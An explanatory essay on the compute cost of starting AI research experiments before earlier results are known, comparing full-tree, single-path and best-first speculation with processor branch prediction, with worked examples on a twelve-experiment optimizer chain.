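# The compute cost of running research experiments ahead of their results

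## Why experiments wait for one another, and what running ahead means

Running ahead means starting an experiment before anyone knows whether the project will need it. A laboratory with spare computers can start follow-up experiments for every result its current experiment might give, or only for the most likely one. Either way, it will probably run some experiments that turn out to be useless, in the hope of finishing sooner. This tradeoff matters most where experiments are slow and thinking is fast, and AI research is becoming an extreme case.

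An experiment in AI research usually involves training a model. Training gradually adjusts the numbers inside the model (its parameters) using a large body of data, mostly on specialised chips called GPUs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes research as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Increasingly, an AI agent, a model that acts on its own over many steps, does all of this. According to *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026), which presents one such system, a typical training run takes hours to days.

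The range around that is wide. At the short end, an agent that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set to work on a small language model ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements (Fortune, 2026). At the long end, the research group Epoch AI expects training runs for the largest models to reach about nine months by around 2027, and argues that longer runs would make little economic sense. Those giant runs are mostly not experiments, though. Denain and Wu (2026) point out in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the run that produces a named model follows a long exploration at various smaller scales, and that exploration is where researchers use one result to decide what to try next.

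The thinking between runs is getting very fast. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on which the model GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that speed, a 3,000-token training script takes four seconds. The training run itself takes as long as before, which is why the agents in *Athanor* (2026), an automated research campaign of about four days, spent only 3.6% of their time reasoning. OpenAI adds that its researchers commonly launch a batch of experiments overnight and read the results in the morning, and it expects the faster model to let them fit several such cycles into a working day. That is possible only where the experiments are short, or where reading and planning were the slow part.

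### More machines, same wait

Computer engineers distinguish latency, the time it takes to finish a fixed task, from throughput, the number of tasks finished in a fixed time. Washington University in St. Louis' lecture slides *CSE560 Performance* illustrate the difference with a car and a bus on a ten-mile route. The car carries five people at 60 miles an hour, and the bus carries 60 people at 20 miles an hour. The car has lower latency because it makes the trip in 10 minutes, while the bus takes 30. But the bus has higher throughput, delivering 60 people in an hour to the car's 15, counting the empty drive back. A second bus would raise the buses' total to 120 people an hour without shortening anyone's trip.

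In research, throughput is the number of experiments finished per day. Latency is the time to get through a chain of experiments in which each one depends on the one before. Extra machines greatly increase throughput. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that runs one experiment at a time, so its search stalls during every run, and on heavy tasks it tests roughly 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day. The paper's own agent was given eight GPUs, each working on a separate candidate, which raised throughput about eightfold but didn't make any single candidate train faster.

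A test by SkyPilot, which makes a tool for launching computing jobs, looks at first like a counterexample, because higher throughput did save time. Its staff gave the agent in autoresearch, Karpathy's program, 16 GPUs instead of the standard one. On one GPU, the agent edits the training script for about 30 seconds, waits five minutes while the model trains, and spends another 30 seconds reading the result, so it runs about 10 experiments an hour. On 16 GPUs, it ran about 90 an hour and reached its best result in roughly 8 hours, compared with 72 in a simulation of the single-GPU agent.

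The agent could run most of its experiments in parallel because they did not depend on one another's results. To choose the model's width, it tested six widths at once in five minutes, where a single GPU would have needed half an hour. But it could not start tuning the best width until it knew which one that was. Each cycle took six minutes with one GPU or with sixteen, so a chain of dependent experiments in the eight-hour session could have at most about 80 steps. The extra GPUs let the agent learn more at each step.

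Putting all the spare chips into the one run that everybody is waiting for speeds it up, but only to a point. Training proceeds by small updates, each starting from the numbers that the previous one produced, so the thousandth update can't begin until the 999th is done, however many chips are available. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this the serial depth of experiments and explains that more compute allows more streams of experiments to run at once, while shortening any one stream takes better technology, such as faster chips. Researchers dispute how much this limit will hold back automated AI research, but not whether it exists.

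### A chain of twelve experiments

In some research, each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, let a single agent redesign an image-recognition network over about a hundred experiments, strictly one at a time. After each run, the agent kept the change if it improved on the best version so far and discarded it otherwise. The next experiment started from whichever version was better, and nobody could know which that was until the run ended. The project took about ten weeks, although the median run took only 2.5 hours and the longest about six days. Safdar and Saadeldin chose to run experiments one at a time because testing several changes in parallel makes it harder to tell what effect each one had, and they accept that this takes more calendar time.

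In a smaller chain of the same kind, a laboratory has 12 experiments to do, each a single two-day training run. Each experiment has two possible results, keep the change or drop it, and each result leads to a different next experiment. Done in order, the chain takes 24 days.

The first few experiments might go like this. The laboratory already has a model that it trained with AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. Experiment 1 trains the same model with Muon, a newer optimizer. If the Muon model is better, Muon replaces AdamW in the recipe. Experiment 2 keeps whichever optimizer was chosen and halves the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. Experiment 3 starts from the resulting recipe and doubles the batch size, the amount of data behind each adjustment. Each later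 experiment, up to the twelfth, likewise starts from the recipe that the previous one produced.

*Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) provides realistic learning rates for the second step. The best rates on a small model were 0.002 for AdamW and 0.004 for Muon, and on a larger model they were half that. Experiment 2 would therefore run at 0.001 if AdamW wins and at 0.002 if Muon does. The laboratory can't just tune one optimizer and copy the settings to the other, because even similar optimizers may need very different settings, as Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. They also found that tuning only the learning rate in one widely used recipe could make training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast.

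Checking Experiment 1 after a day doesn't help much either. Wen and colleagues also found that the error curves of different optimizers can cross several times late in training, as the learning rate falls, so the optimizer with the lowest error halfway through may well not have the lowest at the end.

How well guessing works depends on what the laboratory measures. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, trained models of 30 million to 600 million parameters with both Muon and AdamW. Muon consistently gave the lower error at the end of pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, so it is the better guess for a laboratory that measures pretraining error. After fine-tuning, a shorter second stage on a particular task, AdamW did better once the models had seen enough pretraining data. On one set of mathematics questions,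 the changeover came at 320 tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. If the laboratory cares about the fine-tuned model and its own model is near the changeover, it has no easy guess, and Experiment 1 is worth running.

### One round with three experiments

Each of the 12 experiments is a *serial step*, meaning the laboratory needs its result before it can choose the next experiment. A *round* is the time one experiment takes, which here is two days. Any number of experiments can run in the same round if there are enough machines. Running the 12 experiments in order takes 12 rounds.

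Now triple the machines. On the first morning the laboratory starts the Muon run, and along with it both versions of Experiment 2.

| Run started on day 1 | Use if Muon wins | Use if AdamW wins |
|---|---|---|
| Muon at 0.004 | settles Experiment 1 | settles Experiment 1 |
| Muon at 0.002 | settles Experiment 2 | none |
| AdamW at 0.001 | none | settles Experiment 2 |

At the end of day 2, all three runs are finished. Suppose Muon at 0.004 has beaten the old AdamW model. The laboratory sets the new AdamW run aside and looks at Muon at 0.002. If that run did better than Muon at 0.004, the laboratory keeps the lower rate. Experiments 1 and 2 are settled in two days instead of the four the orderly laboratory would have needed, and Experiment 3 can begin on day 3. If AdamW had won, the new AdamW run would have settled Experiment 2 just as quickly. Running ahead uses three runs, while the orderly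 laboratory would have used two.

(The unused run may still teach somebody something. If Muon loses at 0.004 but would have beaten everything at 0.002, the orderly laboratory drops Muon and never finds out, while the one that ran ahead has the evidence on its disk. This is a real benefit, but it's hard to put a number on, and the arithmetic is cleaner without it.)

The two versions of Experiment 2 were *speculative experiments*, meaning that the laboratory started them before it knew whether it would need them. A *research tree* is a diagram of all the possible futures. Each node is an experiment, and each branch is a result that leads to a different next experiment. Statisticians have drawn the same kind of diagram for Metropolis–Hastings, a sampling method that proposes a random change, accepts or rejects it, and makes its next proposal from the resulting state. *Patterns of Scalable Bayesian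 Inference* (2016) draws the possible futures of this computation as a tree that splits in two at every node, accept or reject, and describes a scheme that evaluates every path at once on parallel processors.

The size of the tree depends on two numbers. The *branching factor*, *b*, is the number of different next experiments that the possible results of one experiment could lead to. In the example, *b* is 2. *b* is usually much smaller than the number of possible results. A model's final error could take thousands of values, but if the laboratory only checks whether the error went up or down, there are only two possible next experiments. The *depth*, *d*, is the number of serial steps the laboratory runs in one round, including the first, which it is certain to need. Ordinary one-at-a-time research has a depth of 1, and the round in the table has a depth of 2.

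Speed can then be measured in *steps per round*, the expected number of serial steps that one round completes. The round in the table completes two, whatever the results. If the laboratory bets on one result, the number depends on whether the bet is right. Suppose it has machines for only two runs, so it starts Muon at 0.004 and Muon at 0.002 and omits AdamW. If Muon wins, the round completes two steps. If AdamW wins, it completes one, and Experiment 2 has to start from scratch on day 3. With even odds, the average is 1.5 steps per round. A forecaster who was right nine times in ten would raise it to 1.9, nearly the two steps that come from covering both results, with one run fewer.

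Completing more steps per round speeds up a project proportionally only if the rounds don't get longer, and in some systems they do. *PreSTO* (Jiang, Theodoropoulos and Deng, 2026) applied the accept-or-reject tree to sampling answers from language models. In two of its three sets of tests, running ahead cut the number of rounds by a median factor of 3.9, but each fuller round took about 2.1 times as long, and the median speed-ups were 1.71 and 1.91. In the example laboratory, every run has its own machines and a round lasts two days however many runs are in it, so two steps per round would halve the wait.

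The laboratory could also start versions of Experiments 3 and 4 on the first morning. How many of the 24 days could it save that way before it ran out of machines? And how accurate would its forecasts have to be before it did better to run experiments for only some of the possible results than for all of them?

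## Counting the experiments needed to cover every possible result

A laboratory that doesn't want to guess an experiment's result can start the follow-up to every possible result before the experiment finishes, and continue this way down to a chosen depth. This is called *full-tree speculation*, and the compute it needs depends only on the size of the tree.

In the optimizer example, the laboratory needs one version of Experiment 1 and two of Experiment 2. It needs four versions of Experiment 3, which could start from any of four recipes (Muon at 0.004 or 0.002, or AdamW at 0.002 or 0.001). By the same reasoning, it needs eight versions of Experiment 4. Finishing all four steps in one round takes 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 experiments, of which the project will use four.

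With a branching factor of *b*, each step needs *b* times as many versions as the step before. The number of experiments for *d* steps, *S*, is

S = 1 + b + b² + … + b^(d−1)

Multiplying both sides by *b* moves every term up one place. Subtracting the original sum then cancels everything except the last term of the new sum and the first term of the old one, which leaves (b − 1)S = b^d − 1, or

S = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

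When *b* is 2, this is just 2^d − 1. Each further step doubles the number of experiments and adds one.

A laboratory usually starts with a certain number of machines and wants to know how many steps ahead it can run. If it can run *P* experiments at once and *b* is 2, it can complete log₂(P + 1) steps per round. With 1,023 machines, that is 10 steps, and an 11th would require another 1,024 machines. With ten branches at every step, 1,111 machines complete only 4 steps, and a fifth would require 11,111 in total.

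### The bill for twelve experiments

Here is what it costs to cover every result in the 12-experiment chain at different depths.

| Steps per round | Experiments at once | Experiments run in total | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 24 |
| 2 | 3 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 8 |
| 4 | 15 | 45 | 6 |
| 6 | 63 | 126 | 4 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 4,095 | 2 |

The first halving of the time, from 24 days to 12, raises the number of experiments from 12 to 18, or half an extra experiment for each day saved. The last halving, from four days to two, raises it about 32-fold, from 126 to 4,095, or nearly 2,000 extra experiments for each day saved.

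In between, the number of extra experiments needed to save each day rises quickly. Going from 12 days to 8 takes 2.5 extra experiments per day saved, going from 8 to 6 takes 8.5, and going from 6 to 4 takes about 40.

Which column matters most depends on whether the laboratory rents or owns its computers. If it rents them by the hour, the main concern is the total. If it owns them, the limit is how many experiments it can run at once. A laboratory with 15 machines can finish in six days instead of 24, but it would need 63 machines to finish in four.

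(The table leaves out five steps per round because there is no point in it. Twelve steps would still take three rounds, of five, five and two steps, and the laboratory would run 31 + 31 + 3 = 65 experiments to finish on the same day as it would with 45. For a given number of rounds, splitting the steps evenly is cheapest.)

The number of experiments needed rises with the number of branches. If every experiment can lead to four next experiments, completing two steps per round takes 2.5 times as many experiments as going one at a time. Three steps per round take 7 times as many, and four take about 21 times as many. Finishing the 12-experiment chain in six days would then take 255 experiments instead of 45, with 85 running at once.

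### What counts as a branch

Because the cost is so sensitive to *b*, it matters how the laboratory counts branches. It has to count the different experiments it might run next. If that choice depends only on whether Muon beat the old model, Experiment 1 has two branches, however many values the error could take.

A more careful laboratory might choose among three decisions after each comparison. It keeps Muon if Muon is clearly better, drops it if it is clearly worse, and repeats the comparison with a different random starting point if the difference is so small that luck could explain it. With three branches at every step, four steps take 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 experiments instead of the 15 needed with two. The laboratory also has to decide in advance what counts as clearly better or worse, because it can only prepare a follow-up for a range of scores if it knows where the range ends.

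Some experiments are harder to reduce to a few branches. Suppose the laboratory chooses its next learning rate by fitting a curve to the errors it has seen so far and taking the lowest point. Then every slightly different error gives a slightly different next experiment, so there are as many branches as possible errors. The laboratory could round instead, by preparing runs at five learning rates and using whichever is nearest to the curve's lowest point. That reduces *b* to 5, but the next experiment's learning rate is slightly off.

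An experiment that picks the best of several candidates has one possible result per candidate. SkyPilot's agent, for instance, tested six model widths at once and then tuned the best one. To have that tuning already under way when the test results arrived, it would have had to start tuning all six.

The number of branches can also differ from step to step. If Experiment 1 has two branches and Experiment 2 has six, then Experiment 3 needs 2 × 6 = 12 versions. The three steps then take 1 + 2 + 12 = 15 experiments, as many as four steps with two branches each.

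At the other extreme, *b* can be 1. If the laboratory will run the same Experiment 2 however Experiment 1 turns out, it can run both at once without wasting either. Such experiments are not really serial steps, even if they were scheduled one after the other.

The laboratory can only prepare for results it has thought of, which may not be every possible result. The Muon run might become unstable halfway through, or its score might be so good that somebody checks the test data and finds that it leaked into the training data. The right next experiment would then be one that nobody has started. The laboratory would still have learned something from Experiment 1, but all the runs it had started in case the result was ordinary would be useless, at least for now.

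Even when a round covers every expected result, a single unforeseen result ends its run of useful steps. If one result in ten is unforeseen, a round with 15 experiments completes about 3.4 steps on average instead of 4, and a round with 4,095 experiments completes about 7 instead of 12.

### Seven programs on an unlimited machine

Computer designers faced the same counting problem more than fifty years ago. A program is a list of instructions, and a processor can often save time by running several at once. But some instructions are conditional branches, which test a value and send the processor to one of two places in the program depending on the result. The processor can't determine which instructions come next until the test is done.

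In *The Inhibition of Potential Parallelism by Conditional Jumps*, Riseman and Foster (1972) examined seven programs written for the CDC-3600, an ordinary computer of the time. They imagined running the programs on a machine with infinite memory and infinitely many functional units, the circuits that carry out instructions. This machine would start every instruction as early as possible.

If such a machine has to wait at every branch, it gains little from its unlimited hardware. *Instruction-Level Parallel Processing* (Rau and Fisher, 1992), a history of the field, reports that early studies, including one by Foster and Riseman, found that programs ran only two or three times faster. *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* (Uht, Sindagi and Somanathan, 1997) gives a lower figure of about 1.6. Programs typically reach a new branch every three to nine instructions, so there is little to run in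 parallel between waits.

Riseman and Foster then let the machine follow both sides of every branch and throw away the side that turned out to be wrong. According to Rau and Fisher, this gave more than ten times as much parallelism as waiting did. Uht and Sindagi, in *Disjoint Eager Execution*, give the average speed-up as 25. (It is a harmonic mean, which keeps one or two very fast programs from dominating the average.)

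The scheme needed too much hardware. To run a typical program ten times faster, the machine had to handle up to 16 unresolved branches at once. Sixteen two-way branches have 2^16 = 65,536 possible outcomes, and Rau and Fisher explain that the scheme would need a separate set of hardware for each. The laboratory's tree grows the same way, but the formula above also counts the experiments leading to the endings, which roughly doubles the number.

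Riseman and Foster stressed how impractical this was. Rau and Fisher admire the study but think its pessimism was misplaced, because Riseman and Foster set out to measure how much parallelism programs contain, then judged the result by the resources needed for one way of exploiting it. That criticism seems right, and it applies to research too. To finish in two days without guessing, a laboratory would need the 4,095 experiments in the table, but it may need far fewer if it is willing to guess.

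In *Limits of Control Flow on Parallelism*, Lam and Wilson (1992) compared several imaginary machines with an "oracle" that is given the outcome of every branch in advance. They point out that a machine without this information can match the oracle only by executing all possible paths, which takes hardware that grows exponentially with the number of unresolved branches.

They also measured how much the foresight would speed programs up. On seven everyday programs, including a compiler and a typesetting program, a machine that waited at each branch ran an average of 2.14 times faster than one that carried out a single instruction at a time. The oracle averaged 158 times faster. Riseman and Foster's figure was 25, but the two aren't directly comparable because the programs and assumptions were different.

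Even the oracle's speedup ranged from 47 times on part of a compiler to 3,283 times on a program that spends most of its time sorting. Waiting for data limited the speedup. An instruction that adds two numbers can't start until both exist, even if the program is certain to need the sum.

Research has the same limit, and the formula for the size of the tree ignores it. In the example, Experiment 2 depends only on which optimizer won in Experiment 1, so the laboratory can prepare for both answers. But if Experiment 2 were to fine-tune the model that Experiment 1 trains, it could not start until that model was trained, no matter how many machines the laboratory had. Running ahead shortens only the waits for information about what to do next.

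By contrast, one of Lam and Wilson's numerical programs, which generates meshes, runs its steps in an order that hardly depends on the numbers it computes. A machine that never ran ahead, and waited only for the branches each instruction depended on, ran this program 3,237 times faster than one instruction at a time. Perfect foresight increased the speedup only to 3,918. This is the processor equivalent of a branching factor close to 1, where there is plenty to do in parallel and almost no need to speculate.

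### Covering a few branches

A laboratory can choose to cover fewer than 16 branches. In the laboratory's table, the first level of running ahead gave the most benefit for the compute used. Wall (1994), in *Speculative Execution and Instruction-Level Parallelism*, found something similar when he simulated twelve programs on machines that could follow both sides of a limited number of branches. Following both sides of one branch raised parallelism by about 30 percent on his two weaker machines and about 50 percent on his two stronger ones. Covering more branches raised it further, but by smaller amounts. These gains are probably slightly overstated, because his simulator didn't schedule the instructions on the wrong paths, which would have taken up room on a real machine.

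Processor makers seem to have decided that even this required too many resources. Smotherman (2010) writes in *Eager Execution / Dual Path / Multiple Path* that he knows of no commercial processor that has executed both sides of a branch. He attributes claims that old IBM mainframes did so to a misreading. Those machines fetched the instructions for both sides from memory so they would be ready, but then processed only one side.

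A laboratory could do what the mainframes did by writing the training scripts for every possible next experiment and running none of them until the current result is in. This takes almost no compute, but it also saves very little time when a fast model can write a script in four seconds and the training run takes two days. To save days, the laboratory has to start running the experiments before the result is in.

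Wall also found that following both sides of eight successive branches, up to 256 paths, gave about as much parallelism as following the single path chosen by a branch predictor with half a kilobit of memory. A branch predictor is a circuit that guesses each branch's outcome from earlier outcomes.

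## How processors guess the branch instead of following both

When a processor reaches a conditional branch, the value it has to test often isn't ready. Suppose a program approves a card payment if the account holds enough money and refuses it otherwise, and the balance hasn't arrived from memory yet. The branch predictor guesses that there is enough money, and the processor starts on the approval code at once. *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* explains that the processor makes its changes to registers and memory final only when all its earlier guesses have turned out right. If the balance is too low, the processor discards the provisional results and starts on the refusal code.

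The same thing happens at each later branch on the guessed path. *RUNLTS* (Koizumi, Maekawa and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most powerful processors can now hold more than 500 unfinished instructions. In many everyday programs, about one instruction in five is a branch, according to measurements in *SPEC CPU2026* (Li, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), so 500 instructions contain roughly 100 branches. A processor that followed both sides of 100 branches would have to follow about 10^30 paths, instead of the single path it follows by guessing.

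A laboratory can do the same. *Single-path speculation* means running only the chain of experiments that follows from the predicted results.

### From a two-bit counter to long histories

A branch is "taken" if the processor jumps to another place in the program, and "not taken" if it carries on with the next instruction. The simplest predictor makes the same guess every time, and *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* puts its accuracy at 40 to 60 percent. Guessing "taken" only for branches that jump backwards raises accuracy to 65 percent, because a backward jump usually closes a loop and most loops repeat.

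A two-bit counter does better by keeping a little history. For each branch it stores a number from 0 to 3. The processor guesses "taken" if the number is 2 or 3 and "not taken" if it is 0 or 1. Once the true direction is known, the counter goes up by one if the branch was taken and down by one if it wasn't, but never above 3 or below 0.

A loop that repeats ten times ends in a branch that jumps back nine times and then lets the program continue. If the counter starts at 3, the first nine guesses are right. The tenth is wrong, and the counter drops to 2. When the program next enters the loop, 2 still means "taken", so the first guess is right and the counter returns to 3. The counter therefore makes one mistake in ten guesses, while a one-bit predictor, which repeats the last outcome, makes two. The one-bit predictor misses the end of the loop, and then misses the start of the next visit because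 the last outcome it recorded was an exit. According to the programming blog Made of Bugs, the counter works because most branches strongly favour one direction, so it is better not to change the guess after one exception.

The counter can guess wrong every time on a branch that alternates. Starting from 1, it predicts "not taken", but the branch is taken and the counter rises to 2. It then predicts "taken", but the branch isn't taken and the counter falls back to 1, where the cycle repeats.

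A two-level predictor fixes this by recording the last few outcomes and keeping a separate counter for each pattern of outcomes. After "taken, not taken, taken, not taken", the alternating branch is always taken, so the counter for that pattern soon reaches 3. The counter for the opposite pattern falls to 0, and from then on the predictor guesses this branch correctly every time. The survey gives accuracies of 78 to 89 percent for two-bit counters on real machines, and typically 93 percent for two-level predictors.

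Modern predictors use much longer histories of past branches. The leading design, TAGE, has several tables, each using a longer history than the one before. It predicts from the longest history that matches the current one (Behrendt, Pun and Nair, 2025, *Taming Wild Branches*). One version tracks up to 3,000 past branches (Lin and Tarsa, 2019, *Branch Prediction Is Not A Solved Problem*).

### How often the guesses are right

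Designers compare branch predictors in an occasional championship. The starting point in 2025 was the winner of the previous championship, held nine years earlier. *CBP2025 Opening Remarks* (Sheikh, 2025) reports that this older predictor made 3.0 wrong guesses per 1,000 instructions on 673 recordings of running programs. The new winner, by Koizumi and colleagues, made 14.4 percent fewer, or about 2.6. Tripling the old design's memory was enough to achieve more than half of that improvement.

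If one instruction in five is a branch, 2.6 mistakes per 1,000 instructions means roughly 98.7 percent of guesses are correct. This figure is approximate because the share of branches varies between programs. The organisers picked recordings with many mistakes, so accuracy should be a little higher on ordinary programs.

Measurements from a real chip fall in the same range. jia.je's *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (INT Rate)* (2026) gives the number of branches and wrong guesses for several programs on an Intel desktop processor. These counts imply 99.2 percent accuracy on the main test of SQLite, a database, and 95.3 percent on the chess engine Stockfish with its older, hand-written method of judging positions. More than a quarter of the wrong guesses on Stockfish came from the code that picks the next move to examine, mostly while sorting the candidates. The order depends on each move's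 score, which is hard to predict from past branches.

### What a laboratory gains from one guessed path

Suppose each forecast names the right next experiment with probability *p*, the *next-step accuracy*, and the laboratory starts a chain of *d* experiments at once. The project is certain to need Experiment 1. The version of Experiment 2 that is running will be useful only if the first forecast was right, which has probability p. Experiment 3 is useful only if the first two forecasts were right, which has probability p². The expected number of steps per round is therefore

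1 + p + p² + … + p^(d−1) = (1 − p^d) / (1 − p)

As the chain gets longer, p^d shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1 / (1 − p), which single-path speculation cannot exceed however many machines it uses.

The formula doesn't include the branching factor because the laboratory runs only one follow-up, whether an experiment has two possible follow-ups or ten. More branches matter only if they make the right one harder to forecast.

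If the laboratory starts the whole remaining chain of 12 two-day experiments at the beginning of every round, the project takes one round plus one more for each wrong forecast. The laboratory has to forecast only 11 results, since nothing follows the twelfth. At 90 percent accuracy, it makes 1.1 wrong forecasts on average, so the project takes an average of 2.1 rounds, or 4.2 days.

| Next-step accuracy | Cap on steps per round | Average days for 12 experiments | Average experiments run |
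|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 13.0 | 45 |
| 0.70 | 3.3 | 8.6 | 32 |
| 0.82 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 24 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 4.2 | 19 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.1 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.2 | 13 |

When forecasts are good, guessing takes far fewer experiments than covering every result. To finish in four days without guessing, the laboratory needed 126 experiments, 63 of them at once. With 90 percent accuracy, it needs about 19, never more than 12 at once, and finishes in 4.2 days on average. If the forecasts are no better than coin flips, it runs 45 experiments and takes 13 days, while covering every result four steps deep took the same number of experiments and finished in six days.

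The cap is 1 divided by the error rate, so it rises slowly at first and then very quickly as accuracy improves. Going from 0.50 to 0.82 accuracy cuts the error rate from 50 percent to 18, which raises the cap from 2 steps per round to about 5.6. Going from 0.90 to 0.95 only halves the error rate, but it raises the cap from 10 steps to 20. *Branch Effect Reduction Techniques* uses the same relation to show that going from 85 to 90 percent accuracy lets a processor run 50 percent further between mistakes.

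The first improvement saves more days, though. It shortens the 12-experiment project from 13 days to 6, while the second saves only about one more day because little waiting is left to remove. A laboratory with poor forecasts can therefore still save a lot of time, even if its cap looks low. At 70 percent accuracy, 24 days of work takes fewer than nine.

### When more machines stop helping

Each step along a guessed path takes the compute of one more experiment, but the chance of using that experiment falls with every step. *Disjoint Eager Execution Tutorial* (Uht, 1997) makes this point about processors. If a laboratory guesses each result with 70 percent accuracy, it will use the seventh experiment in its chain only 12 percent of the time, and the thirteenth 1.4 percent of the time.

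The useful length of a chain depends on the forecast accuracy, p. Getting within 10% of the cap takes 4 experiments when p is 0.50, 7 at 0.70, 22 at 0.90 and 45 at 0.95. Machines beyond that number add almost nothing. If a laboratory's forecasts are right half the time and it follows a single path, it completes only two steps per round, even with a thousand spare machines.

Processors are running into this limit even though their guesses are much better. At 98.7 percent accuracy, the chance of guessing 100 branches in a row correctly is a little better than one in four, so much of the work in a window of 500 instructions may be useless. Wrong guesses also slow a processor more when it can run further ahead. Lin and Tarsa simulated a processor similar to Intel's Skylake and found that removing wrong guesses would make it 18.5 percent faster, and would make a version with four times the capacity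 55.3 percent faster.

### How far research resembles a processor

Processors predict branches with high accuracy because the same branches repeat. The Stockfish test ran 56 billion branches in 47 seconds. A single branch can run millions of times, and its true direction is usually known within a few nanoseconds, so a bad counter is soon corrected. A laboratory running one chain of two-day experiments gets only about 180 results a year, and almost none of them repeat an earlier experiment.

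A laboratory's predictions are most fairly compared with a processor's predictions for branches that have run only a few times. Lin and Tarsa examined six large programs, including a game and two databases, in which 85 percent of the branches ran fewer than 100 times during the recording. Prediction accuracy, averaged over branches, was 85 percent. In the game, where a typical branch ran about 55 times, it was 73 percent. A laboratory with that accuracy would be capped at 3.7 steps per round. Accuracy on the rarest branches ranged from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

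The first time a branch runs, it has no history of its own. *PIP* (Mose, Chadwick and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that avoids this problem for simple loops. It recognises a loop from the calculations the loop performs, finds the value at which the loop will stop, and counts down to that value. It can therefore predict the end of a loop that has never ended before. Forecasting an experiment has to work more like this, using the experiment's design and knowledge of similar experiments. A laboratory has to measure the accuracy of its own forecasts, because it can't infer that from the accuracy of processors.

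A predictor can be right most of the time just by guessing a branch's more common outcome. Constantinou, Perais and Sazeides (2026), in *The Non-Predictability of Mispredicted Branches using Timing Information*, examined a branch in a sorting routine that is taken about 18 percent of the time. The predictor almost always guesses "not taken", so it is right about 81 percent of the time but wrong nearly every time the branch is taken.

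The same approach works on research in which most ideas fail. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements in 700 experiments, so a forecaster that always predicted "no improvement" would have been right 97 percent of the time, which gives a cap of 35 steps per round. Such frequent failure is a good reason to run ahead, but it also makes forecasting less necessary. When nearly every change fails, nearly every experiment starts from the same recipe, so the laboratory could have run most of them in parallel without any forecasting.

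Another difference is that a conditional branch has exactly two destinations, both known in advance, while an experiment can have an unforeseen result. If one result in ten is unforeseen, p can't be higher than 0.9, and the cap is 10 steps per round however good the forecaster is.

A wrong guess also wastes much less on a processor than in research. Behrendt and colleagues put the usual delay at 15 to 30 clock cycles, a few billionths of a second. The discarded work still uses energy. In one benchmark program that Constantinou and colleagues simulated, more than half the instructions in the processor's window were on the wrong path, even with a predictor of unlimited size. But that work ran on circuits that would otherwise mostly have been idle, whereas a discarded training run may have taken two days of GPU time that another project could have used.

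Processor designers still cover every outcome when doing so takes little computation. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, describes a predictor that prepares its guesses one block of instructions early. A block with seven branches has eight possible exits, so the predictor prepares seven guesses for each exit, 56 in all, and uses seven of them. This is practical because each guess takes only a table lookup, whereas running the code at all eight exits would take far more computation.

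The comparison with processors makes running experiments early look worse than it is. A wrong forecast wastes compute, but it doesn't delay the laboratory if the machines would otherwise have been idle. The correct experiment starts when the result comes in, just as it would have if the laboratory had waited.

The discarded work can also be useful. A processor keeps almost nothing from a wrong path, although Constantinou and colleagues note that it may have fetched some data that the right path needs. It also has to remove the wrong guess from the predictor's history, as the rules of the Championship Branch Prediction (2025) explain. A laboratory keeps the results of its unused runs, as in the Muon example, and can check any forecasts it made of them. These extra results and checks are useful because the main chain produces only 180 results a year.

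The formula also treats every forecast as equally reliable, which is wrong for processors and surely wrong for research. In the smaller programs that Lin and Tarsa studied, ten branches caused an average of 55 percent of the wrong guesses in each stretch of 30 million instructions. Uneven reliability doesn't change the average number of days in the table, which depends only on how many forecasts are wrong, but it does change how a laboratory should use its machines. If the laboratory can tell beforehand that Experiment 3 is a coin flip and the rest are nearly certain, it can run both follow-ups to Experiment 3 and only one follow-up to each of the others.

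## Dividing a fixed number of experiments among the likeliest branches

In *best-first speculation*, a laboratory with machines for *P* experiments lists the experiments the project might need, works out the probability that it will need each one, and runs the *P* with the highest probabilities. It can therefore run both follow-ups to an experiment with two equally likely outcomes and only one follow-up to every other experiment, whereas full-tree speculation runs every follow-up and single-path speculation runs only one for each experiment.

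The laboratory calculates the probability of needing an experiment by multiplying the probabilities of the results that lead to it. Suppose it gives Muon a 70 percent chance of beating AdamW, and gives the lower learning rate a 70 percent chance of beating the higher one, whichever optimizer wins. There are four versions of Experiment 3. The project has a 49 percent chance of needing the one that starts from Muon at the lower rate (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), a 9 percent chance of needing the one that starts from AdamW at the higher rate, and a 21 percent chance of needing each of the other two.

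With three machines, the laboratory would run Experiment 1, which it is certain to need, and the Muon version of Experiment 2, which has a 70 percent chance of being useful. The third machine should run the version of Experiment 3 that has a 49 percent chance of being useful, because the AdamW version of Experiment 2 has only a 30 percent chance.

### Why the likeliest experiments are the best ones

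Score each experiment in the round 1 if the project turns out to need it and 0 if it doesn't. The number of steps the round completes is the total of the scores. The average of a total is the total of the averages, even when the scores depend on one another, and the average score of an experiment is just the probability that the project needs it. So

steps per round = the sum, over all experiments run, of the probability that the project needs each one

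The three experiments above complete 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 = 2.19 steps on average. Covering both results of Experiment 1 instead would complete 1 + 0.7 + 0.3 = 2 steps.

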